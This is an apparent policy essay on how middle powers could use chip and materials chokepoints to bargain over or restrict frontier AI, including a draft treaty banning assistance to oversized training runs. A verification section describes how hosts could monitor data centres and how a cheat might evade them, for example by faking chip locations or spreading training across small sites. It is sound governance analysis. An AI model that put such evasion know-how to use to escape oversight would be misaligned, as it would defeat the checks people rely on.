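The best-known refusal in the chip industry began when a Chinese chipmaker ordered one of ASML's EUV machines. The machine contained too few American parts for the United States to block the sale under its own rules. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a pro-Trump newsletter post by Amuse on X, describes how Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, pressed the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to stop the sale. American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, the export licence lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine.

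The Netherlands has barred EUV sales to China since 2019 and extended the ban to the best DUV machines in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026). In September 2024 it also took over the licensing of two older models that the United States had started to control. So the Netherlands gave in to US pressure each time, at the expense of its own largest company.

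The refusal has slowed China's chipmaking without stopping it. SMIC uses DUV machines to make AI processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950, but industry insiders think only about 40 per cent of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80, so SMIC needs twice as many wafers for the same number of working chips. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, says Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have.

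A government that announces its refusal in stages also gives the other side time to prepare. Chinese companies used the years between restrictions to stock up on chipmaking machines. Their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024, and by one estimate their fabs now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

### China withholds rare earths and wins a concession

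China has used a chokepoint against the United States itself. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for cars, aircraft and weapons. After Trump raised tariffs in April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals, and some carmakers soon had to pause production for lack of magnets. In June the two governments agreed that China would approve more licences and that the United States would lift several new export curbs, including one on chip-design software.

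A second, larger round began in September 2025, when the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms on its blacklists. China answered in October with much wider controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened an additional tariff of 100 per cent. After Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of the month, China suspended its October controls for a year. The United States suspended its September rule for the same period and cut one of its tariffs.

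This is the best evidence that withholding a material can change a superpower's policy. It worked within weeks, partly because a new refinery takes years to build and because China could offer to resume sales. China also doesn't rely on American protection, unlike the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Buyers can take a long time to replace such a supplier. After China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, Japan spent the next decade paying for mines and refineries elsewhere, yet it still bought more than half of its rare earths from China.

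### Nexperia, split between two countries

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes simple chips that cost a few cents each and are used in almost every car. In September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia's decisions, saying it wanted to stop the company from moving operations to China. China responded by banning exports of Nexperia chips packaged in Dongguan, and carmakers ran short, according to The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*.

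The Dutch government suspended its order in November 2025, and China relaxed its ban. China got the government to back down, but Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia because a Dutch court had separately taken it away. Managers appointed by the court have since proposed that Wingtech keep the Chinese operations while outside investors take majority control of the rest. Wingtech calls this an expropriation, according to *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

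Nexperia's two halves had depended on each other because the European factories made many of the wafers and the Dongguan plant handled about 70 per cent of the company's shipments. The Chinese half began looking for other sources of wafers in the last quarter of 2025. By September 2026 it had largely rebuilt its supply chain in China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026), which relies partly on an interview with the head of that half. If he is right, the Chinese half replaced its European supplier in about a year. The dispute pushed each side to learn to do without the other, though simple chips are much easier to replace than EUV machines.

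### Chips in exchange for AI

Several analysts have considered how middle powers should use these positions, and most want to use them to get AI rather than to stop it. The boldest plan comes from Forethought, a British research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. Its author expects American companies to develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and fears that this would leave Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan dependent on American goodwill. He proposes that they keep supplying the United States with chips in return for access to the best models on the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces.

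The plan depends on the middle powers having an alternative to the United States. If the United States refused them access, they would threaten to sell their chips and chipmaking machines to China. Forethought admits that this is "pretty far outside the Overton window", the range of ideas that politicians will discuss in public, but argues that opinion may shift as governments grasp what advanced AI means for their security. It also argues that the United States would give way because it needs its allies' chips to stay ahead of China.

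Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, shares the goal but is wary of the threat. He argues that middle powers cannot build frontier AI, because the United States and China are far ahead in capital, energy, chips and talent and are expanding faster than anyone else plans to. He thinks national champions such as France's Mistral are useful only as a fallback. He wants governments to negotiate as importers, offering sites and energy for data centres in return for long-term guarantees of access, and using their positions in the supply chain to get better terms. In his view, the United States should remain their main partner even if China starts to offer a competitive product.

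Leicht's *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* describes what a country would need to get access to the best models if the great powers shared them only with trusted partners. It would have to be so embedded in a great power's supply chains that cutting it off would do that power too much harm, and it would have to show that it could keep secrets. The Netherlands probably meets the first condition because of ASML. But a Dutch threat to sell to China would destroy the trust that the second requires, which is a good reason to doubt Forethought's plan.

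Under both plans, the middle power would also feel the effects of a dispute before the United States did. Leicht distinguishes between an exporter that overcharges, one that restricts supply and one that cuts a country off, and he notes that nobody can stockpile AI services. The United States could end a country's access to American models in a day. If that country stopped its chip exports in response, American developers would still have all their existing chips, and after a month they would be about a month behind.

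Forethought argues that allies should demand kill switches, meaning an agreed way to destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. The United States seems unlikely to agree to this while it still has a choice. Leicht suggests more modest protection, such as secure domestic data centres for defence work and contracts with several suppliers. He also thinks an outright cut-off is a serious but unlikely danger, because it would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time.

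Chatham House lists specialised supply as one of four paths for middle powers, alongside aligning with a superpower, pooling resources and buying from several sides. It calls ASML a bargaining chip for the Netherlands and recommends that countries trade such strengths for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models. It also warns that nobody knows which companies will matter as much in the 2030s. Governments should therefore find their strengths early and block foreign takeovers of them, as Britain failed to do when Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

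Liu agrees that power in AI comes from controlling a particular step in the supply chain. She thinks ASML's machines could be used to cut any country off from advanced chips. She notes that Germany and South Korea purify about 69 per cent of China's silicon, although China produces the most raw silicon. But she warns that Japan's controls on chemical exports pushed South Korea to make its own supplies. She would rather see small groups of trusted countries whose companies depend on one another, so that none of them can bully the rest.

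Japan's case weakens Liu's point about ASML less than it might seem, because South Korea could learn to purify a chemical in a few years, while no country has yet copied an EUV machine. Her warning fits the materials stage well and the lithography stage poorly, at least until the 2030s. She doesn't discuss the problem that a country refusing alone would face all the pressure from the United States. If the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea acted together, the United States could not play one against another.

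Access would not satisfy a government that thinks frontier AI is too dangerous to build. Forethought suggests that middle powers demand a pause if the United States is heading for global dominance, but it expects the United States might refuse and regards a pause as a stopgap. A country that sells chips in return for access also gives its own companies and army a reason to want the next model, which would make it harder to stop supplying chips later for safety reasons. TPNW members avoided this conflict by promising never to help with nuclear weapons under any circumstances, which ruled out this kind of trade.

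### What the United States could do in return

The United States already restricts other countries' chip industries through its foreign direct product rule, under which it claims control over some goods made abroad if their makers used American technology or software. According to Omroep Brabant, the rule doesn't overturn Dutch law but adds American restrictions on Dutch companies. If ASML ignored the rule, it would risk losing its American parts, software and customers.

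The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would use this power more aggressively by restricting sales to China of most remaining DUV machines and the servicing of machines already there. Allies would have eight months to adopt equivalent rules, after which the United States would apply its own. A House committee approved the House version by 36 to 8 in April 2026, and in early December Congress was deciding whether to attach the bill to the annual defence budget law.

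The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, and the European Union also objected. ASML earned 19 per cent of its revenue in China in the first nine months of 2026. Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The Netherlands wants to decide for itself what its companies may sell. It is resisting a demand to block more sales, which is nearly the opposite of what someone hoping to slow AI would want.

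These rules can stop ASML from selling to China, which would undermine Forethought's fallback, but they cannot force ASML to sell to TSMC or Intel. If the Netherlands refused to supply the companies that make American AI chips, the United States would need other ways to put pressure on it. It could withhold the light source made in San Diego, but then ASML could not build the machines the United States wanted.

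If the United States retaliated with tariffs or withdrew military protection, the refuser would suffer more than the United States would. In 2025 the United States agreed to limit its tariff on most South Korean goods to 15 per cent after South Korea promised $350 billion of investment. About 28,500 American troops are stationed in South Korea, and Taiwan would probably need American help to survive a Chinese invasion. New Zealand lost its security guarantee after refusing a port call by one old destroyer, and it could live with the loss, but Taiwan could not. The United States also cares much more about chips than it did about that port call.

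The United States also depends on its allies' chipmakers. It could not replace TSMC or the Korean memory makers for years, so a president who punished them too harshly would damage American AI companies as well. This may be why the United States has preferred to offer these companies customers, subsidies and lower tariffs in return for building fabs on American soil. A fab in Arizona gives an ally more to lose in a dispute and makes the United States less dependent on fabs abroad.

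### Will the chokepoints last?

Taiwan's position is the most likely to weaken. TSMC is building about 20 fabs around the world, including several in Arizona, and is considering Texas as a site. It has said that about 30 per cent of its most advanced capacity will eventually be in Arizona. The other 70 per cent would still be mostly in Taiwan, and withholding it would cause a severe shortage. But the United States could give its frontier developers priority access to chips from the Arizona fabs and let makers of phones and cars bear most of the loss.

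The Netherlands would lose much less from this shift, since a fab in Arizona needs the same EUV machines as one in Taiwan. But it has already refused them to China, so it could now withhold only DUV machines and servicing from Chinese chipmakers. Chinese toolmakers are catching up on the simpler equipment. Bernstein estimates that they accounted for more than 25 per cent of the tools sold to Chinese chipmakers in 2026, up from less than 10 per cent in 2021. A pseudonymous lithography expert quoted by the Hindustan Times thinks a servicing ban would help them further, because Chinese engineers could take over the abandoned machines, hire ASML's local staff and learn how everything works.

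Barnett, writing about AI safety, sees a similar risk. He notes that a handful of fabs make nearly all high-end AI chips, so governments could track new chips much more easily than chips already sold. He worries that they will lose this chance if production spreads. A new way of making chips without today's huge fabs could spread it, but he thinks this is unlikely in the near term because new processes have taken decades to mature. Forethought thinks leverage falls faster than this, because each year's lead in AI makes the United States richer and stronger than the countries trying to bargain with it.

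For now, though, suppliers are still in a strong position by some measures. TSMC's share of contract chipmaking is at a record, memory is scarce, and no major new memory fab is due before 2028. CXMT's share of the DRAM market slipped from 10 to 9 per cent in the third quarter. Suppliers probably have more power over frontier AI projects in 2026 and 2027 than they will in the early 2030s. By then, more fabs will be running in the United States, and China may have a working EUV machine.

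## What would a ban on assisting dangerous AI projects have to say?

A ban on assisting dangerous AI projects would first have to define which projects it covers. The TPNW forbids help with acts that the treaty itself bans, such as making or possessing nuclear weapons. No treaty bans any kind of frontier AI development, so a government that promised today not to assist "dangerous AI projects" would be committing to almost nothing. Its ministers could not tell a power company which customers to refuse, and no court could decide whether the company had complied.

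States without a frontier developer could adopt a definition among themselves, as the TPNW's members did, even if the developers' own governments did not accept it. That definition would determine which contracts their chipmakers, banks and electricity companies had to turn down.

### Defining the forbidden project

A limit on training compute is the easiest definition of a dangerous project to apply. Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a 1 followed by 24 zeros. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published Barnett's paper on tracking chips. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can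 reliably predict that before training, whereas a developer knows roughly how much compute it has booked.

Other lawmakers have chosen higher numbers. The EU's AI Act gives developers extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP. California's 2025 law on frontier AI starts at 10²⁶, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, note. Neither law bans training above its threshold. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take two years to reach 10²⁴, and the other times follow from that:

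| H100 chips | 10²⁴ FLOP (proposed ban) | 10²⁵ FLOP (EU duties) | 10²⁶ FLOP (California duties) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |

The times are based on chips running at half their top speed and losing no speed when they work together, so real runs would take longer. Even so, the proposed ban would cover projects far below the frontier, since between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025.

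The proposed limit is low because training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, the low end of the range that Barnett cited. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ today. A fixed limit would therefore allow increasingly capable models, so their draft also restricts research into better training methods and lets a technical body lower the limit at short notice.

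Campaigners often define the project by its aim instead. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls for a ban on superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Voters can easily understand this, but a bank would struggle to apply it, because a developer asking for a loan can describe its project as a better assistant. Other developers openly aim for superintelligence, and a ban on helping them could cover everything they do, including their chatbots. The word is also losing its meaning, because American officials now use it for AI in general, as in the headline of VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

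Scher and colleagues combine the two definitions. Their draft presumes that anyone who trains above the limit without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove that intent. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly bans toxic chemicals by purpose, which leaves factories free to use chlorine, and also lists particular chemicals and quantities that countries must declare.

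A government could also limit its refusal to work that lacks agreed safeguards. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that rules can constrain how companies develop and release frontier AI in ways auditors can check. A developer could then regain a supplier's help by changing its practices. Those refusing could therefore bargain, which TPNW members cannot do.

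The difficulty is deciding which safeguards are enough. Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought the science of testing models was too young to establish many important facts about them (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). A weak standard could do harm by certifying a dangerous project. A compute limit with exemptions for runs that pass agreed checks seems the most workable approach. The draft by Scher and colleagues already allows exemptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

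### A treaty led by the United States and China

The draft has 15 articles. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would decide policy, and the two countries could amend the treaty for all members. Members would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or their equivalent, into declared sites open to inspectors. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector.

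Members could normally sell AI chips to one another but not to outsiders. Selling chipmaking machines, even to another member, would require the consent of both Council members, the United States and China, so the Netherlands would be giving each of them a veto over ASML's exports. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. If a state kept building, members could respond with sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes.

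Article VIII comes closest to the TPNW's bans. Members must not "assist, encourage, or share prohibited research". It lists funding, hosting, teaching, publishing and supplying controlled chips as examples. Including funding settles part of the argument over financing that the TPNW left open, but the article doesn't mention owning shares.

It also covers only research. Another article stops members from allowing an oversized training run on their territory, so hosting is covered. But suppose a bank in a member state lends money for such a run in a non-member, and the developer uses methods everyone already knows. The bank has not funded prohibited research, and the run is not on a member's territory, so neither article applies. A lawyer could argue that the opening article forbids the loan, because it bars members from permitting activities that materially advance towards superintelligence.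 It would be simpler to add oversized training runs to the list of things nobody may fund.

In a follow-up post, MIRI explains that the duty not to assist would also apply to a member's citizens and companies abroad. A researcher who moved to a non-member to continue banned work could face arrest. Members would also ban imports of AI services from non-members, so that companies outside the treaty could not undercut those inside it.

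The ban on research would restrict work on better ways of making AI chips and on more efficient chip designs, so ASML, TSMC and SK hynix would have to submit much of their development work to monitoring and might have to stop some of it. These companies' governments would be giving up future exports as well as present ones.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. In November 2026, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He and Xi agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but left this out of their written statements. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) asks whether states would accept the monitoring that a ban on superintelligence needs, and compares such proposals to the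 failed 1940s plans for international control of atomic energy.

### A coalition without the superpowers

A rival proposal starts with middle powers. It would combine limits and inspections like those in MIRI's draft with measures to force other countries to accept them. Members would control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from outsiders. As an outsider's AI research passed agreed limits, members would escalate from sanctions to a broad embargo and then to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence. Members would act simultaneously so that no single country faced retaliation alone.

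The agreement would come into force once its members had 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada together have more than a quarter of world GDP but only about 9 per cent of the population, so they would need India, or four or five other very large countries. Neither threshold measures control over the supply of chips and chipmaking machines, which a refusal depends on most. A coalition that met both thresholds without Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have few chips or machines to withhold.

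These measures mostly penalize outsiders for their conduct, whereas the TPNW's bans are promises about a member's own conduct. Isolation would end lending and hosting along with all other business. For the stages before that, the proposal's outline focuses on trade and omits hosting and shareholding, so a member could stop selling chips to a developer while one of its state funds bought the developer's shares.

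The most serious objection is that the United States could press the members one at a time, offering each a reason to leave early. One of the plan's proponents has conceded that the first version did not address this and has suggested very heavy penalties for leaving, but these might deter ministers from joining. The right of self-defence is even less credible against nuclear-armed states.

### Adapting the tests of assistance

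Under Norwegian People's Aid's reading of the TPNW, a government's help counts as assistance if it contributes significantly to a forbidden act that is under way or near in time, and the government knows this. All three tests need changes to work for AI.

A contribution's share of a project's total resources is a poor measure of its significance. Another thousand chips would make little difference to a developer with a million, yet a thousand chips can pass the proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. A better test is whether the help would be enough for a run over the limit within, say, a year. That takes about 32 H100s under the proposed limit and about 3,200 under California's threshold. The lower limit would require governments to police purchases that many universities could afford.

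Proving that a seller knowingly helped a banned project is harder for chips than for missile parts, which have few other uses. The same chip can train a frontier model or forecast the weather, and the seller usually doesn't know which the buyer plans to do. A treaty could require buyers of large numbers of chips to declare how they will use them and to accept checks. The law could treat a seller that didn't ask as if it had known the chips' purpose.

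The hardest part of drafting the ban is deciding when the duty to refuse begins. A large data centre takes much longer to build than a model takes to train, so if the duty began only when a run was about to start, the host would already have provided the land, the power lines and the building. The ban should therefore apply from the time a developer seeks a site that could support an oversized run, unless the operator agrees to monitoring.

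The treaty would also have to cover models after they are trained. The TPNW bans keeping warheads as well as making them. Under an AI treaty that banned only training, a developer could train a model in breach of the rules and then run it in any member's data centres.

### Four acts put to the tests

If a government lets a foreign developer carry out an oversized training run on its territory, it has assisted the project, even if the developer could have done the run elsewhere. Splitting the run among five countries should make no difference, because each host still provides a fifth of the compute, which is easily significant. But each host may see only an ordinary workload at its own site, so the treaty would need to count the run as a whole and require the hosts to share their records.

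Whether selling general-purpose chips counts as assistance depends on the buyer. Selling 50,000 chips to a developer with an announced training run is assistance, while selling eight to a hospital is not. Most sales to cloud companies fall in between. Frontier developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so a seller can't assume that any single order will go to a frontier project, but over a year it can be nearly certain that some of its chips will. A strict reading of the knowledge test would then prohibit the whole trade. Scher and colleagues avoid this by judging sales by their destination instead, since chips in a member state are open to inspection. A customs officer could apply their rule, but it would also cut off hospitals in countries that had not joined.

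An index fund that owns shares in Alphabet or Meta has usually given them no new money, so it has not assisted their AI projects. A sovereign wealth fund that joins a developer's funding round does provide new money, and the developer spends much of it on chips. If the developer has announced an oversized run, the investment passes all three tests. New investment matters more for AI than for nuclear weapons, because frontier developers, unlike warhead makers, keep needing new investors.

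Supplying electricity to a data centre that only serves users is not assistance with training. Scher and colleagues deliberately allow existing AI services to keep running. Users' payments may help to fund the developer's next model, but if that counted as assistance, every subscriber would be assisting too. The electricity supplier would be assisting a banned activity if the treaty also prohibited running models trained in breach of the limit and the data centre ran one.

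The power company might also be wrong about what the data centre does, because the later stages of training can look much like serving users. The draft counts those stages as training and sets a lower limit, 10²³ FLOP, for further training of existing models. The company cannot tell the difference from its electricity meter, so someone has to inspect the data centre.

### How a host could check

A port authority cannot board a foreign warship to look for nuclear weapons, but a host country can make inspection a condition of the permits and electricity that a data centre on its territory needs. Scher and Thiergart mostly considered how the United States and China might check on each other. A host dealing with a company has an easier task, because it can search the building and fine the owner.

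Inspectors would begin by counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none were removed. Newer chips might report their location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world, though someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. Occasional visits would not be enough, because the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could hold about 240,000 H100-equivalents, which could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than an hour.

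The host could instead require the operator to account for how it used its chips. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so the operator would have to explain more than 96 per cent of them to show that too few remained for a banned run. It would also have to keep the unexplained hours from adding up to a banned run over several months. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trusted and check the results against the records.

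Slowing the connections between chips is probably the most useful method for a host that wants AI services but no frontier training. In Scher and Thiergart's example, groups of 128 chips have fast links within each group and very slow links to everything else. The slow links can carry text answers but not the constant exchange of data that a large training run needs. Inspectors would need access to the equipment but not to the company's code.

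Scher and Thiergart found that most of the more technical methods would need years of development. They also worried about training spread over many small sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, which a single host could not detect. Measuring power use would probably not expose a determined cheat. Interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers could help with all of these problems, and governments already know how to do both.

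MIRI's draft requires chips to be switched off if checking fails. A host could adopt that rule by itself, but the developer might go elsewhere to avoid it, and the American government might object to foreign inspectors working close to an American company's most valuable models. To reassure governments, the draft allows less physical access at sensitive sites.

### Trade and investment law

A government also needs domestic legal powers to refuse. The United States can control exports of purely commercial goods, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, and EU law lets a member state restrict additional items for reasons of public security. The Netherlands used that power to restrict exports of DUV chipmaking machines in 2023.

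World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid bans on exports to other members. In 2014 China lost a case over its limits on rare earth exports, which it had defended as a way to conserve a scarce resource. The rules allow exceptions to protect human life, if a government does not discriminate arbitrarily between countries, and to protect essential security interests. The security exception lists nuclear materials and arms but not computer chips. A country withholding chips would have to argue that frontier AI had created an emergency in international relations, and a WTO panel ruled in 2019 that judges may examine such claims.

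An import ban on AI services would raise similar questions. In 2005 the WTO accepted that the United States could ban online gambling to protect public morals, but faulted the ban because it appeared to treat some domestic betting more leniently. A country that barred American AI services while promoting its own equally powerful models would probably lose a WTO case for the same reason.

Joining an AI treaty would not cancel a country's obligations to states outside it, but a widely supported treaty would strengthen its case for restricting trade with them. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, bans trade in certain chemicals with non-members, and no government has challenged this at the WTO. In 2003 WTO members approved a waiver for the controls on "blood diamonds". The United States would probably oppose a waiver for AI.

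It would help for a ban to define the prohibited act and apply the same rule to every country. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, warns that export controls aimed at particular states risk undermining the legitimacy of all such controls. A rule against supplying any training run above a set size, American or Chinese, would be easier to defend than a rule against supplying the United States.

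The WTO has not had a working appeal court since 2019, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing. Investment treaties may be a bigger threat, because they let companies sue governments directly. Many protect only existing investments, so refusing a new site is usually safer than closing an old one. After Germany accelerated its exit from nuclear power, it agreed in 2021 to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion, and the Swedish company Vattenfall dropped its arbitration claim. But Uruguay defeated Philip Morris in 2016 over cigarette packaging rules that applied to every seller. A host could lower the risk by writing the compute limit and the right to switch off chips into its permits before construction starts.

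### What middle powers' laws contain now

A ban on assistance would have little existing law to build on. Schwab and colleagues examined rules on general-purpose AI, the broad category that includes frontier models, in 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU. Sixteen of the 20 had rules in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 per cent of the provisions were binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction required developers to have their models evaluated.

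Existing prohibitions are also poorly suited to this purpose because they address the use of AI systems nearly four times as often as the systems' capabilities. A country might, for example, forbid a company to use AI to manipulate voters but have no rule about training a model that could do it. Most of the regulators had their powers before general-purpose AI became an issue, and almost none of the bodies that test models can act on what they find.

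The EU has the strongest starting point, since its law already defines general-purpose models and uses a compute threshold. Schwab and colleagues think that other countries can fill some gaps at home before governments agree on what to prohibit. A duty to report large training runs would be a sensible first step, because a government cannot refuse a project it doesn't know about.

Some advocates would use access to markets, rather than supplies, as leverage. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil offer access to their combined markets in return for independent audits and tests before release. This would work best if developers made one model for the whole world. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute about whether they would. One side expects companies to give European regulators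 more paperwork and change nothing else. The other thinks that safety measures built into a model will spread, because a separate version for each market costs too much.

### Who would join, and who would stay out

Countries with little to withhold would find it easiest to join, as with the TPNW. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed closer coordination and an international AI agency, but this commits them to much less than refusing to host a data centre would. MIRI expects small states to hesitate over the cost of monitoring, and suggests that richer members pay for it and share their computing with poorer ones. The TPNW could not include a similar offer, because there is no safe version of nuclear weapons to share.

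Countries whose refusal would matter most are instead committing to cooperate with the United States on AI supply chains. On 15 November 2026 the United States announced a declaration on the subject with nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Qatar and the UAE. The signatories call for joint action against "economic coercion, supply chain disruptions, and non-market policies", according to VOA. The declaration seems to be aimed at China, but a signatory that later withheld memory chips from American developers would be causing the kind of disruption it had promised to oppose. The Netherlands and Taiwan are not among the nine.

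Countries that depend on American models also have to consider losing them. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order, according to Brookings' *Middle Power AI Agency*. The order showed how quickly Washington can cut off access, though it was not aimed at a country that had refused to help. Forethought advises middle powers to back up their deal for access by building industries that complement AI, such as robots and batteries, which a finance minister would find much easier to accept than a ban on assistance.

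A government might still join if it thought a frontier project could kill its own citizens. Scher and colleagues cite surveys in which many AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more. If ministers believed that, they would consider the loss of some investment minor by comparison. Without that belief, they would focus on the losses from joining, which are easier to measure than the danger.

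### Could refusal make frontier AI shameful?

Refusing to assist an AI project could spread disapproval of it even without causing a shortage of compute, as the TPNW's supporters hope to spread disapproval of nuclear weapons. But unlike another country's warheads, an AI model may be helping doctors and programmers in the country that refuses. A government that turned away a developer's data centre but kept using its chatbot would look inconsistent.

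The stigma would therefore have to attach to a particular kind of project. This has worked for other technologies with respectable uses. Almost every government condemns chemical weapons, though few people object to the chemical industry. In 1995 governments also banned laser weapons designed to blind people, before they were standard equipment in any army, and surgeons went on using lasers. A ban on building superintelligence would also target one kind of project, and tens of thousands of people signed a 2025 statement calling for such a ban until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. It would be hard to make people as angry about a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a reason to name the aim in a treaty's title and leave the threshold to an annex.

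Developers may be more sensitive to disapproval than nuclear-armed states are, because companies have to recruit engineers and keep customers. Some of their leaders also acknowledge the danger, so a refusal that quoted them would be awkward to answer. Sam Altman of OpenAI, for example, has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

The usual answer to disapproval is that someone else would build the technology anyway, and Elon Musk has suggested that this is why he takes part. One country's refusal doesn't rebut that argument, so disapproval would have to reach his rivals as well. The American government is also proud of the industry. In Shenzhen, Trump called the technology "almost completely good", though he also warned that it needs watching.

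There are some signs of unease that countries refusing to help could build on. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed calls by world leaders at the UN in September for pacing and coordination, but wanted practical solutions to follow. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on the risk of losing control of superintelligence. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared it and called for a ban. None of these people was responding to a country that had refused to help. A refusal would give them an example to point to, and it would probably carry more weight if the country had given up a data centre that its own voters wanted.
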